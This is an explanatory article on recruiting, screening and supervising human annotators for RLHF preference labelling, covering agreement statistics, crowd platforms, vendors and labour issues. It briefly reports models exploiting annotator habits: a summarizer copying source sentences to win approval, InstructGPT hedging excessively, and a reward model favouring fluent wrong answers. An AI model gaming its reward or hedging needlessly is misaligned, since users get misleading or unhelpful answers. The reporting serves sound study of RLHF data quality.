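# Recruiting and Screening Annotators for Preference Labeling

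## What do preference annotators do, and how is their agreement measured?

Preference annotators are people whom AI developers pay to read several responses from a language model and say which is best. Developers then train the model on those choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the objective in advance. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as a method in which people define the objective and refine it during training. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers rely on the annotators' choices, and it therefore matters who the annotators are and how they were screened.

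Two research groups independently proposed learning from pairwise preferences in 2011. Other researchers applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and OpenAI began applying it to language models in 2019. Published accounts call the people who judge the outputs labelers, raters, crowdworkers, contractors or AI trainers. The job is much the same under each name, though labs now also use domain experts and other language models as judges.

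### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model on a very large body of writing until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, illustrates this with a hand-picked example. When prompted in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, produced three more requests for stories, a reasonable guess at what comes next on a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training on human feedback, began to tell the story.

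Developers call this further training post-training. In the InstructGPT version, annotators first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. They then compared answers that the model had produced. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain this change in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Good written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct response to write, so choosing between two drafts is much easier.

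In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. Response A is two sentences long and recommends blotting the stain, then dabbing it with cold water and a little wool detergent. Response B is a page long. It explains why wine stains wool, lists four methods in order of risk, and ends with advice on drying. Both are accurate. Someone who needs to treat the stain immediately may well pick A, while someone who wants to understand the problem may pick B.

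A lab cannot put a person beside the model for every trial answer in the reinforcement learning stage (InstructGPT's took 256,000 of them per model). So it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what annotators would choose. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $r$. The usual assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

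$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, a prediction that about 73 in 100 annotators would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. If the annotator chose B, the training step lowers A's score and raises B's.

The formula has no term for the annotator, so it treats all annotators as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can bias the reward model. One fix is to multiply the gap between the scores by a reliability number $\beta$ for each annotator. With the scores above, an annotator with $\beta = 2$ picks A 88% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.25$ picks A 56% of the time.

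In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant toward responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The assistant also learns quirks in the annotators' choices. When Ouyang and colleagues asked their model, InstructGPT, what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspect this happened partly because they had instructed annotators to reward epistemic humility, which led annotators to favor answers that hedged and the reward model to score such answers highly.

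### One ranking, many data points

InstructGPT is also the clearest early example of how few people can supply the human data for such a system. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers. Customers of OpenAI's programming interface submitted 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, and contractors wrote the rest.

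For each prompt, an annotator rated between four and nine responses from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking saves time because one ordering gives a comparison of every pair, which means 6 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

Comparisons taken from one ranking all reflect the same annotator's taste. If an annotator who likes bullet points ranks six responses and puts the only two that use them at the top, 8 of the 15 resulting pairs train the reward model to prefer bullet points to plain paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues found comparisons from the same task to be "very correlated", and when they shuffled all the pairs together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They fixed the overfitting by processing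 all the pairs from a prompt together. This did not add a second annotator's judgment, and most comparisons had only one annotator because of cost.

With six responses each, 33,207 prompts produce about half a million pairs, counting the ties that the team later dropped. Split evenly among 40 people, that is roughly 830 rankings and 12,000 pairs each, though the real shares were surely uneven.

To check how much individual taste distorted the result, the team split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. So most of what the models learned was common to the pool rather than specific to individual annotators. But every group had gone through the same screening and read the same instructions,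 so the check provides little evidence about how closely the pool's taste resembles anyone else's.

### Three ways to compare judgments

The most common statistic is inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which two annotators make the same choice on the same item. Computing it requires two people to judge the same item, so a project that pays for one judgment per comparison has to have some items labeled twice. Annotators in this field normally disagree on about a quarter of items. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement (±1.5 points) among the annotators who produced their training data, and 77.3% among a separate group from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test. In OpenAI's earlier work on summarization, researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of items. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports close to 80% among human annotators on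 300 samples, and cites 60% to 75% for comparison.

Researcher agreement uses the same calculation to compare an annotator's labels with those of the team running the project. The calculation treats both sets of labels the same way, but only the annotator loses points when they differ.

Labs also check annotators against gold items, which are test items with answers fixed in advance. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, describe the usual practice, in which experts label a small subset first and the project mixes those items into everyone's work. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) adds that gold items should look exactly like ordinary ones, so that annotators cannot tell when they are being checked. Gold items work much like an answer key for questions of fact, but the "correct" answer to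 a preference question is itself somebody's preference. If researchers supplied that answer, the annotator's score on gold items measures agreement with the researchers.

All of these rates look better than they are, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, $p_e$, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

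$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two annotators might agree on 73% of two-way choices, with each picking the first response half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first on a quarter of items and both pick the second on another quarter, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a widely used scale from 1977, this counts as "moderate" agreement, though the scale's cutoffs were proposed without evidence.

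The correction for chance lowers the score more when choices are lopsided. If both annotators pick the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.68, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. The problem is worse for yes-or-no flags. Two annotators who each mark 10% of responses as harmful at random will agree on 82% of them. For reasons like these, Klie and colleagues advise against reporting percent agreement on its own. Kappa requires the same two people to judge every item, which seldom happens in large projects, so many researchers prefer Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is calculated from observed and expected disagreement ($1 - D_o/D_e$) and allows missing judgments and any number of annotators.

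Agreement can be low even when the task is close to fact-finding. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), professors, postdocs and students read research papers and recorded how each one described its annotators. They had fixed answer options and had done pilot rounds, but reached an alpha of only 0.585. The study then used a language model to extend the audit to 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025, and found that they often don't report agreement values, pay or training.

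### What an agreement rate leaves open

Agreement shows that a procedure is repeatable, but the answers can still be wrong. Suppose Response B had told the user to finish with a hot rinse, which shrinks wool. Two annotators who have never washed a wool sweater may both choose B for its thoroughness. *TaP* found that language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but models that learned from much the same text can also share the same mistakes.

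Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Two annotators drawn at random would agree about 73% of the time in each of three quite different pools. In the first, all annotators could share one taste but apply it carelessly, so that each picks the more popular response 84% of the time. In the second, they could be unanimous on 46% of items and guess on the rest. In the third, nobody is careless or guesses, but half the annotators like brief answers, half like full ones, and the two groups disagree on 54% of items. More care would help the first pool, and clearer items or a "no preference" option would help the second. The third has no labeling problem to fix, but someone must decide whose taste the assistant should follow.

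Real pools are presumably a mixture. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that annotators can seem to disagree about values when they are only interpreting the question differently. Asked which response is more "helpful", one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Each answers their own interpretation consistently, so the remedy is a better-worded question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines how labs combine these judgments. When a lab pools them and fits a single score, the pooling method determines which of several acceptable readings the model learns from.

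Instructions also affect agreement rates. The InstructGPT team told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A careful annotator could rank the same two responses in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions. High agreement may therefore mean that annotators share a view, or only that they are following the same instructions.

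### From applicant to annotator

Annotators are recruited, tested and trained before a reward model learns from their choices. The lab posts the work on a crowdwork platform, hires a managed vendor to find people, or recruits its own staff. Applicants then take a test, such as a set of questions with known answers or a trial task that experts review. Those who pass are trained. For InstructGPT, training consisted of an onboarding process, detailed written instructions that the researchers kept revising, and a shared chat room where annotators could ask about hard cases.

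Monitoring continues throughout the work. Besides using gold items and double labeling, supervisors read random samples of each annotator's output to check for carelessness, fraud, and labeler drift, a gradual change in standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and proposes catching it with calibration tasks and periodic audits.

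Klie and colleagues list ways supervisors can respond to what they find. They can give bonuses or more demanding work to annotators who do well, retrain those who do not or return their batches, and remove annotators as a last resort. Removing annotators also changes the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the annotators with the least consistent ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

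## Where do labs find preference annotators?

Labs recruit annotators through crowdwork platforms, freelance marketplaces and managed vendors, or hire them as staff. On a platform, the lab picks the annotators, explains the task and sets the pay, while the platform processes the payments. A managed vendor does all of this and returns finished comparisons. The arrangement strongly affects how much a lab sees of the people whose choices train its reward model. Anthropic's researchers talked to their main annotators every day in 2022, while OpenAI's researchers in 2019 mostly saw numbers from a vendor's software.

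### Crowdwork platforms and freelance marketplaces

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small tasks that computers struggled with, such as image tagging and transcription. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* (August 2026) reported that the site had once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks. Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026).

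A customer, called a requester, posted a task with a price, and by default any active worker could take it. *Selecting eligible workers*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes how requesters could filter workers by country or US state, number of completed tasks, the share of those tasks that requesters had approved, or Masters status. Amazon gave Masters status to workers with a strong record over thousands of tasks and charged requesters extra for using it. Requesters could also set their own qualification test and open the task only to people who passed, as AWS's *Working with custom qualification types* mentions.

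Approval-rate filters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were a crude way to screen annotators. Amazon treated anyone with fewer than 100 submitted tasks as having a 100% approval rate, because a single rejection would otherwise change the rate too much. A requester who asked for 95% approval therefore admitted every newcomer, unless it also required a minimum number of completed tasks. A worker could also earn a thousand approvals by tagging images, which is weak evidence of how well that person compares two essays.

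On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject a submitted task, after which it was approved automatically. Mechanical Turk took no part in the decision and told workers to contact the requester with questions. The lab therefore did most of an employer's work, other than finding the workers.

Prolific, a platform that universities and companies use to find research participants, does more of the vetting itself. A lab builds the task in its own software, links to it, and chooses among more than 300 audience filters while a counter shows how many people still qualify. The lab then sets the pay and publishes the task, and Prolific advertises that it can do this without speaking to staff. Prolific checks participants' identities when they join and tests some of them on skills that AI developers want. According to its *Participants skilled at AI tasks*, participants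 earn the "comparative reasoning" label by picking the best of several AI responses according to a set of criteria and justifying the choice. A lab that uses this label gets people who have already passed a test of preference judgment, though the test was written by Prolific rather than the lab.

The lab can still add its own screening step. Prolific automatically pays anyone who fails it a small reward that the lab sets in advance, according to Prolific's *Finding the right participants*. The lab can also message participants, pay bonuses, and save groups of participants. Prolific's *Find, filter, favourite* recommends saving a group the lab has already trained so that it can invite them again. According to Prolific's *How can I be sure of who is taking these tasks?*, the lab can download a detailed, de-identified demographic profile of everyone who completes a task. This is an advantage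 over Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic had to survey its workers to learn whose preferences it was collecting.

Upwork works more like ordinary hiring. A client posts a job, interviews applicants and signs a separate contract with each freelancer. On hourly contracts, the freelancer logs time from Monday to Sunday, the client has until the end of the following Friday to query it, and Upwork then releases the money (*How hourly contracts work*). Its optional time tracker takes about six screenshots an hour and counts clicks, scrolls and keystrokes without recording what the person typed. Upwork warns clients that reading and thinking produce low activity. A preference annotator who spends eight minutes on two long answers and then clicks once can therefore look idle.

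For the *SQuALITY* dataset, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) used Upwork to hire people to read short stories, summarize them, and rank one another's summaries. They posted an open call for a paid interview, in which applicants studied an example and then completed a practice task. The researchers read the results themselves and hired the top third. They had ruled out Mechanical Turk because they thought it would be hard to get good work there on such a slow and detailed job.

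### Anthropic's 2022 workforce

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Anthropic used both kinds of site at once. Annotators wrote a message to a language model, chose the more helpful of two responses, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The datasets held about 162,000 comparisons, around four per conversation.

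The researchers began by inviting US-based Mechanical Turk workers with Masters status. They had also tried the site's general and international workers and found their work considerably worse, though they judged this from spot-checks, not a systematic study. They evaluated only the roughly 20 workers who had done the most work and produced about 80% of the data, reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. From these they drew up a list of "select" workers to keep, and they banned a few people whose work was very poor. They then hired freelancers on Upwork after similarly light vetting.

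Anthropic screened its annotators first by how much they worked and then by review. A thoughtful person who had time for only a few conversations a week would probably never have reached the second step.

Around 30 select workers, about half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, received the high-priority tasks. A looser group of Mechanical Turk Masters worked less regularly, mostly on provoking harmful responses.

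The select group was split about evenly between Mechanical Turk workers and Upwork freelancers, but the Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of its comparisons in a given week. An average Turk worker therefore produced between four and almost six times as many as an average Upwork freelancer. Bai and colleagues explain that the Turk workers chose to take on more work, and that paying them by the task encouraged quick conversations. They could easily pay Upwork freelancers by the hour, which they thought helped them get very high-quality interactions, and they kept both sources.

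The imbalance matters because the reward model gave every comparison the same weight. About 15 people, who had an incentive to work fast, had at least four times as much influence on the select group's data as the 15 who were paid by the hour. If their preferences differed, the reward model would mostly have learned those of the faster annotators. Bai and colleagues do not report whether they differed, so it is unclear whether this happened.

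Anthropic talked with its select workers every day in a Slack channel. Researchers announced new tasks and discussed difficult cases there, and workers reported bugs and problems with pay. At one stage, the model in the interface generated many candidate answers and showed only those that a reward model scored highly, which slowed every turn. Workers paid by the task told the researchers they were losing money, and the team raised the rate. Anthropic aimed to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage, and it often gave Turk workers bonuses when they lost time to technical faults.

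Despite close contact with the researchers, the annotators agreed with them only about 63% of the time on a sample of roughly 320 comparisons. Anthropic had not selected annotators for how often they agreed with researchers.

### Scale AI's benchmark procedure in 2019

OpenAI's first experiments in training language models on human preferences relied on a managed vendor, Scale AI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. OpenAI's software sent Scale a piece of text and four candidate outputs, and Scale's software sent back the number of the one annotators chose as best. OpenAI also provided a few lines of instructions for each task and about 100 example comparisons that its researchers had made.

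Scale first taught the task to a few annotators it already trusted. They judged a large set of outputs, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed as benchmark items, which are gold items whose answers come from the vendor. Scale mixed these into the work of a larger group of freelancers and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. How likely a freelancer was to get a benchmark item next depended partly on that estimate. Freelancers who did badly on the benchmark items lost access to the work. Scale also occasionally checked quality against a small number of labels from the researchers.

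Under this procedure, the correct answers were the ones Scale's trusted annotators agreed on, and freelancers stayed if they chose the same answers. OpenAI's researchers influenced these answers through their instructions and examples but did not choose them item by item. The benchmark was probably easier than the actual labeling, because it only included items that several people agreed on, while much of the reward model's training data consisted of close calls between similar outputs. A freelancer could score well on the benchmark and still be guessing on many of the close calls.

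Scale also could not fully hide the test. The benchmark items came from the language model before training, so they looked just like real items at first but could be told apart from them as training changed the model's writing. It is unknown whether any freelancer exploited this.

Ziegler and colleagues measured label quality after collection. Scale had sent 5% of items to five different annotators. For each of two tasks, the team took 100 of these items, and two researchers labeled each one. With four options, two people choosing at random would match 25% of the time.

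| Who is compared | Cheerful stories | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two Scale annotators | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a Scale annotator | 44% | 38% |

(The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, but the detailed table in its appendix assigns those figures to pairs of annotators.)

The labels contained a real signal, though a much weaker one than the researchers' own labels did. On the summaries, annotators agreed with one another somewhat more often than with a researcher. The gap is not much larger than the margin of error, but it would be expected if the annotators shared a habit that the researchers lacked. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. They had told annotators to penalize inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned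 copying. The trained model ended up copying whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

The researchers had also asked for very fast turnaround, because they expected to need fresh labels during training, and Scale had changed its usual quality checks to provide it. The researchers could not easily tell what those changes cost, because customers did not see the quality-control questions that freelancers answered or the labels that Scale threw away. Ziegler and colleagues note that in a short project these can easily outnumber the labels that the customer receives.

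### The vendors of 2025 and 2026

Labs now tend to rely on vendors like Scale AI and Surge AI for difficult judgments, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026). These vendors often recruit annotators through platforms with different names, such as Scale's Outlier and Surge's DataAnnotation. Outlier's clients have included Meta, OpenAI and Google. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* dates the work for OpenAI and Google to before Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

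The job has changed less than the companies. Under Outlier's general instructions, quoted in La Nación, the annotator reads a conversation, evaluates two models' responses to the same prompt, chooses the better one and explains why. Some projects add conditions. A Spanish mathematician told the newspaper that he often has to write the prompt himself, and that at least one of the two responses has to contain an error. He grades both on criteria such as accuracy, tone and formatting before he picks the better one. In such projects, the vendor's rules influence which prompts the reward model learns from as well as which responses annotators choose.

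Mercor recruits professionals, including lawyers, investment bankers, astronomers and poets. A Wall Street Journal story, carried by Mint around January 2026, describes the process. Many find the company through LinkedIn, where existing contractors post openings because Mercor pays a $250 referral bonus. An AI system interviews them, and those who get an offer sign a contract and install software that tracks their time. When one academic objected to a clause about her intellectual property, an AI assistant called "Melvin" told her that Mercor could not amend the contract. The contract did not name the client whose models she would help train.

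Once the work starts, a vendor's annotators usually talk to the vendor's team leads rather than to the lab. One contractor told Bianet that all communication on her project ran through Slack and that the team leads rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines. Partway through, the lab sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and the number of people on the project tripled. She had nothing like Anthropic's 2022 channel, where annotators could tell the researchers that a change was costing them money.

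Other vendors come from recruitment or engineering services. Micro1 sold an AI hiring service, and its founder built a labeling business after data-labeling companies began using the service to find engineers as annotators. Turing started by matching companies with remote programmers, and Handshake AI belongs to a job site for students and graduates. GlobalLogic, an engineering firm that Hitachi owns, has supplied people to rate the answers of Google's AI products.

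Vendors offer different pay depending on whom they want to recruit. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, found Outlier advertising up to $180 an hour for US doctors, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. A cardiologist might design difficult cases, review model-written reports and rank the model's responses.

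The companies' statements about their size count quite different things:

| Company | Stated size | What the figure counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier (Scale AI) | More than 900,000, in 52 countries | Registered "experts" | Outlier's own page, via La Nación, October 2026 |
| Mercor | Over 30,000 | Contractors hired during 2025 | Mint, around January 2026 |
| Mercor | More than 30,000 | Experts the company declares | Infobae, November 2026 |

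In May 2024, Prolific claimed on its website, *Easily find vetted research participants and AI taskers at scale*, that it had more than 150,000 active participants. These people mostly take part in research and surveys, so the number who label preferences is surely much smaller.

Outlier's figure of 900,000 needs the most caution. According to the same page, the platform has paid out more than $600 million, or about $670 per registered person. The 35 European contributors in the study that La Nación covers earned an average of 1,214 euros a month, so the typical registered account has earned a few weeks' pay at most. Many of the 900,000 have presumably done little or no work. Scale itself has a little over 1,000 employees, according to its website.

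Mercor's figure is closer to a count of people who work, though it doesn't show how many were working at one time. Mercor also claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet. At that rate, the 30,000 people it hired in 2025 would have come from 1.5 to 3 million applicants. That seems too high, so the two figures may not count the same thing.

For several other vendors, the press reports revenue instead. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch in August 2026, gave annualized gross revenue of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. Gross revenue includes the money that a vendor passes on to its annotators. Micro1's net revenue was between $150 million and $200 million, which would leave 60 to 70% of the gross for contractors and other direct costs. (The article states that Micro1 keeps that share, but its own figures point the other way.)

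If Mercor passes on a similar share, it pays its contractors about $1.3 billion a year. At an assumed average of $80 an hour, that would very roughly cover 16 million hours, or the full-time work of 8,000 people. Mercor advertises rates from around $45 to $250 an hour, so the real figure could easily be half or double that. Even so, the estimate suggests that most of the 30,000 contractors work part-time or only for a while. Some of them write prompts or solutions instead of comparing responses.

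A lab that buys from these companies knows much less about the annotators than the vendor does. Outlier requires identity documents and a video of the annotator's face, and the privacy group noyb has complained to regulators in four countries that Outlier also records keystrokes and mouse movements, according to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026). Scale called the claims unfounded, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors turn on the screen-recording tool themselves (The Straits Times, *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*).

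### In-house raters and researchers

Some labs employ annotators directly. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has employed staff it calls AI tutors, though it later cut many of those jobs. With in-house annotators, the lab does the recruiting, testing and paying itself and answers the annotators' questions. It knows their names and backgrounds, and it can change the instructions the same day someone spots a problem.

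Researchers are the easiest in-house judges to trace because they describe their own labeling in their papers, but they label very little. Ziegler and colleagues made about 100 examples for Scale and later labeled a few hundred items to check Scale's work, while the summarization models used 60,000 comparisons. Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 comparisons from a dataset several hundred times that size.

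Researchers' labels can differ sharply from what annotators reward. In one test comparison that Anthropic's researchers wrote by hand, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The researchers marked one response as better because it admits not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent explanation with mistakes, such as the claim that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher.

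Bai and colleagues suggest that the model failed partly because a person had written the bad answer, while its training data contained only answers from models. But the annotators may also have taught it to prefer bad answers. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and it noticed that they often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking on them.

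### Mixed pools

Many projects combine these sources, as OpenAI did when it used both a marketplace and a vendor for InstructGPT.

The *SQuALITY* team hired 11 writers on Upwork and, after reaching the limit of what it could spend there, hired 7 undergraduates from its own university. The Upwork writers earned $13 for each writing task and $8 for each reviewing task. They could also earn bonuses, including 50 cents for every pair of summaries that they ranked in the same order as the group's combined ranking. The students earned $20 an hour because their employment contracts did not allow bonuses. Only the Upwork writers therefore had a financial reason to guess what the others would prefer.

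Wang and colleagues kept the students and the Upwork writers apart, so neither group reviewed the other's summaries. Preference datasets are seldom separated this cleanly, because labs usually pool all the comparisons. But a lab that records the source of each comparison can at least train a reward model on all but one source and test it on the one left out, as the InstructGPT team did with groups of labelers.

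## How does a lab choose between crowd platforms, vendors and its own staff?

Labs mix sources partly because each is good at different things. A vendor can find a cardiologist, but the vendor's managers will probably supervise her. Staff can work on secret projects, but the lab has to keep paying them when there is little to label. In documented cases, labs weigh direct contact with annotators, control over who is admitted, legal responsibility for the workers, confidentiality, expertise, and how quickly they can add or drop people.

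### Contact with annotators

OpenAI collected comparisons of Reddit summaries in two projects that together come close to a test of the value of direct contact with annotators. In 2019, it sent the work to Scale AI and saw little beyond the finished labels. For the 2020 project, it hired annotators through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, another labeling company, and had them all work on its own website. The site let researchers assign different comparisons to different people and gave annotators space to question an item or explain a choice. Researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements in one-to-one video calls.

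In 2019, annotators agreed with a researcher on 38% of Reddit items, while two researchers agreed with each other on 61%. In 2020, on the comparisons that researchers had labeled most, annotators agreed with a researcher 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 2019 task had four options and the 2020 task had two, but correcting for chance makes the results roughly comparable. After that correction, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while agreement among researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46.

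Besides adding direct contact, OpenAI trained the 2020 annotators with immediate feedback and dropped those who agreed with its researchers too rarely. Dropping them would raise the agreement rate by itself. Still, a lab can evidently recruit through vendors and handle the supervision and software itself.

The InstructGPT team kept its pool of annotators small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people working full-time. The team acknowledged that so few people could not represent everyone who would use the model, and that researchers passed on their own preferences when they answered annotators' questions about edge cases.

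*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Peking University project whose researchers considered Mechanical Turk and Upwork but hired a local annotation firm because they wanted legal agreements and face-to-face meetings. The annotators judged whether responses were safe, then ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. After hearing from the firm's annotation team early on that people found it hard to keep the two apart, the researchers wrote guides with examples. Once labeling began, the firm's quality-control staff collected annotators' questions and took them to the researchers, sometimes daily. The researchers therefore heard about problems quickly, though mostly through the firm.

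### Admission and legal responsibility

The Safe RLHF team also kept some control over admission. The firm chose about 200 candidates to take a test, and the researchers supplied the answer key. Candidates had to match the key at least 90% of the time, and 70 passed.

The researchers then checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. A check of this size catches bad batches more reliably than mediocre ones. For example, if the researchers check 50 items from a batch of 500 and would agree with only 85% of the whole batch, it still has about a one in five chance of passing. Dai and colleagues did not aim for complete agreement because the firm could not have provided it at a sustainable cost, and it might have added the researchers' own biases to the data.

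A lab that recruits on a marketplace can choose individuals directly, but the law limits the criteria it can use. The InstructGPT team wanted people who could recognize offensive speech aimed at many groups, but it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. It asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, and used the answers as one selection criterion.

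Hiring through a vendor also shifts much of the legal responsibility for workers from the lab to the vendor. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified contractors, failed to pay for waiting time, monitored screens invasively and exposed people to disturbing material. Surge faces class-action claims over wages and misclassification. Mercor had already faced three class actions in seven months over its use of independent contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. In these reports, the claims are against the vendor, even though a lab may have set the task and the deadline.

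Such claims can also threaten a lab's supply of annotators. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the annotation firm told creditors in late 2026 that it was winding down. A lab whose vendor closes has to find new annotators and teach them its standards.

### Adding and dropping people

Vendors let a lab expand or end a project without hiring or firing anyone itself. One contractor with two years on a project for Yandex, the Russian search company, told Bianet that his whole team of 30 learned by email that the project was over. Another worker's hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks, after the project tripled its workforce. The lab avoids paying idle staff, but the annotators can't count on steady work, and people who understood the task leave with little reason to return.

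Fast growth can also weaken quality control, as it did when OpenAI asked Scale for quick turnaround in 2019. Crowd platforms supply less work than their size suggests, as Anthropic found when a handful of people produced most of its Mechanical Turk data.

### Confidentiality after Meta's investment in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta's rivals had been sharing proprietary data and prototype products with Scale for its annotators to work on. After the deal, they worried that Meta could learn their research priorities, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

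Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million there in 2024, around 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Sources told Reuters that Google had been diversifying its suppliers for more than a year, but that the Meta deal led it to try to end all its key contracts with Scale. It approached competing vendors the same week, and the way its contracts were structured would let it move quickly. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly pulling back. Scale said its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customer data.

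OpenAI's exit is weaker evidence of concern about confidentiality. Its finance chief first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing Scale out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). The spokesperson said that the phase-out had begun before Meta's investment, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide. That explanation is convenient for a company that had just contradicted its finance chief, but Reuters' sources also dated the decision to several months earlier.

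Competing vendors benefited from the departures. Turing's chief executive called neutrality "essential", and Handshake's said demand had tripled overnight. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many labs now wanted in-house annotators to keep their data secure. All three had a commercial interest in their claims, including Foody, whose company offers technology for recruiting in-house annotators.

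A vendor is neutral in this sense if no competing lab owns a large share of it, but it may still sell to rival labs, including Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American data companies, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to win more clients there.

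### Mercor's breach

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI services, to steal login credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The extent of the theft is uncertain. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. Bianet reports that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. One class action covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's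 *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

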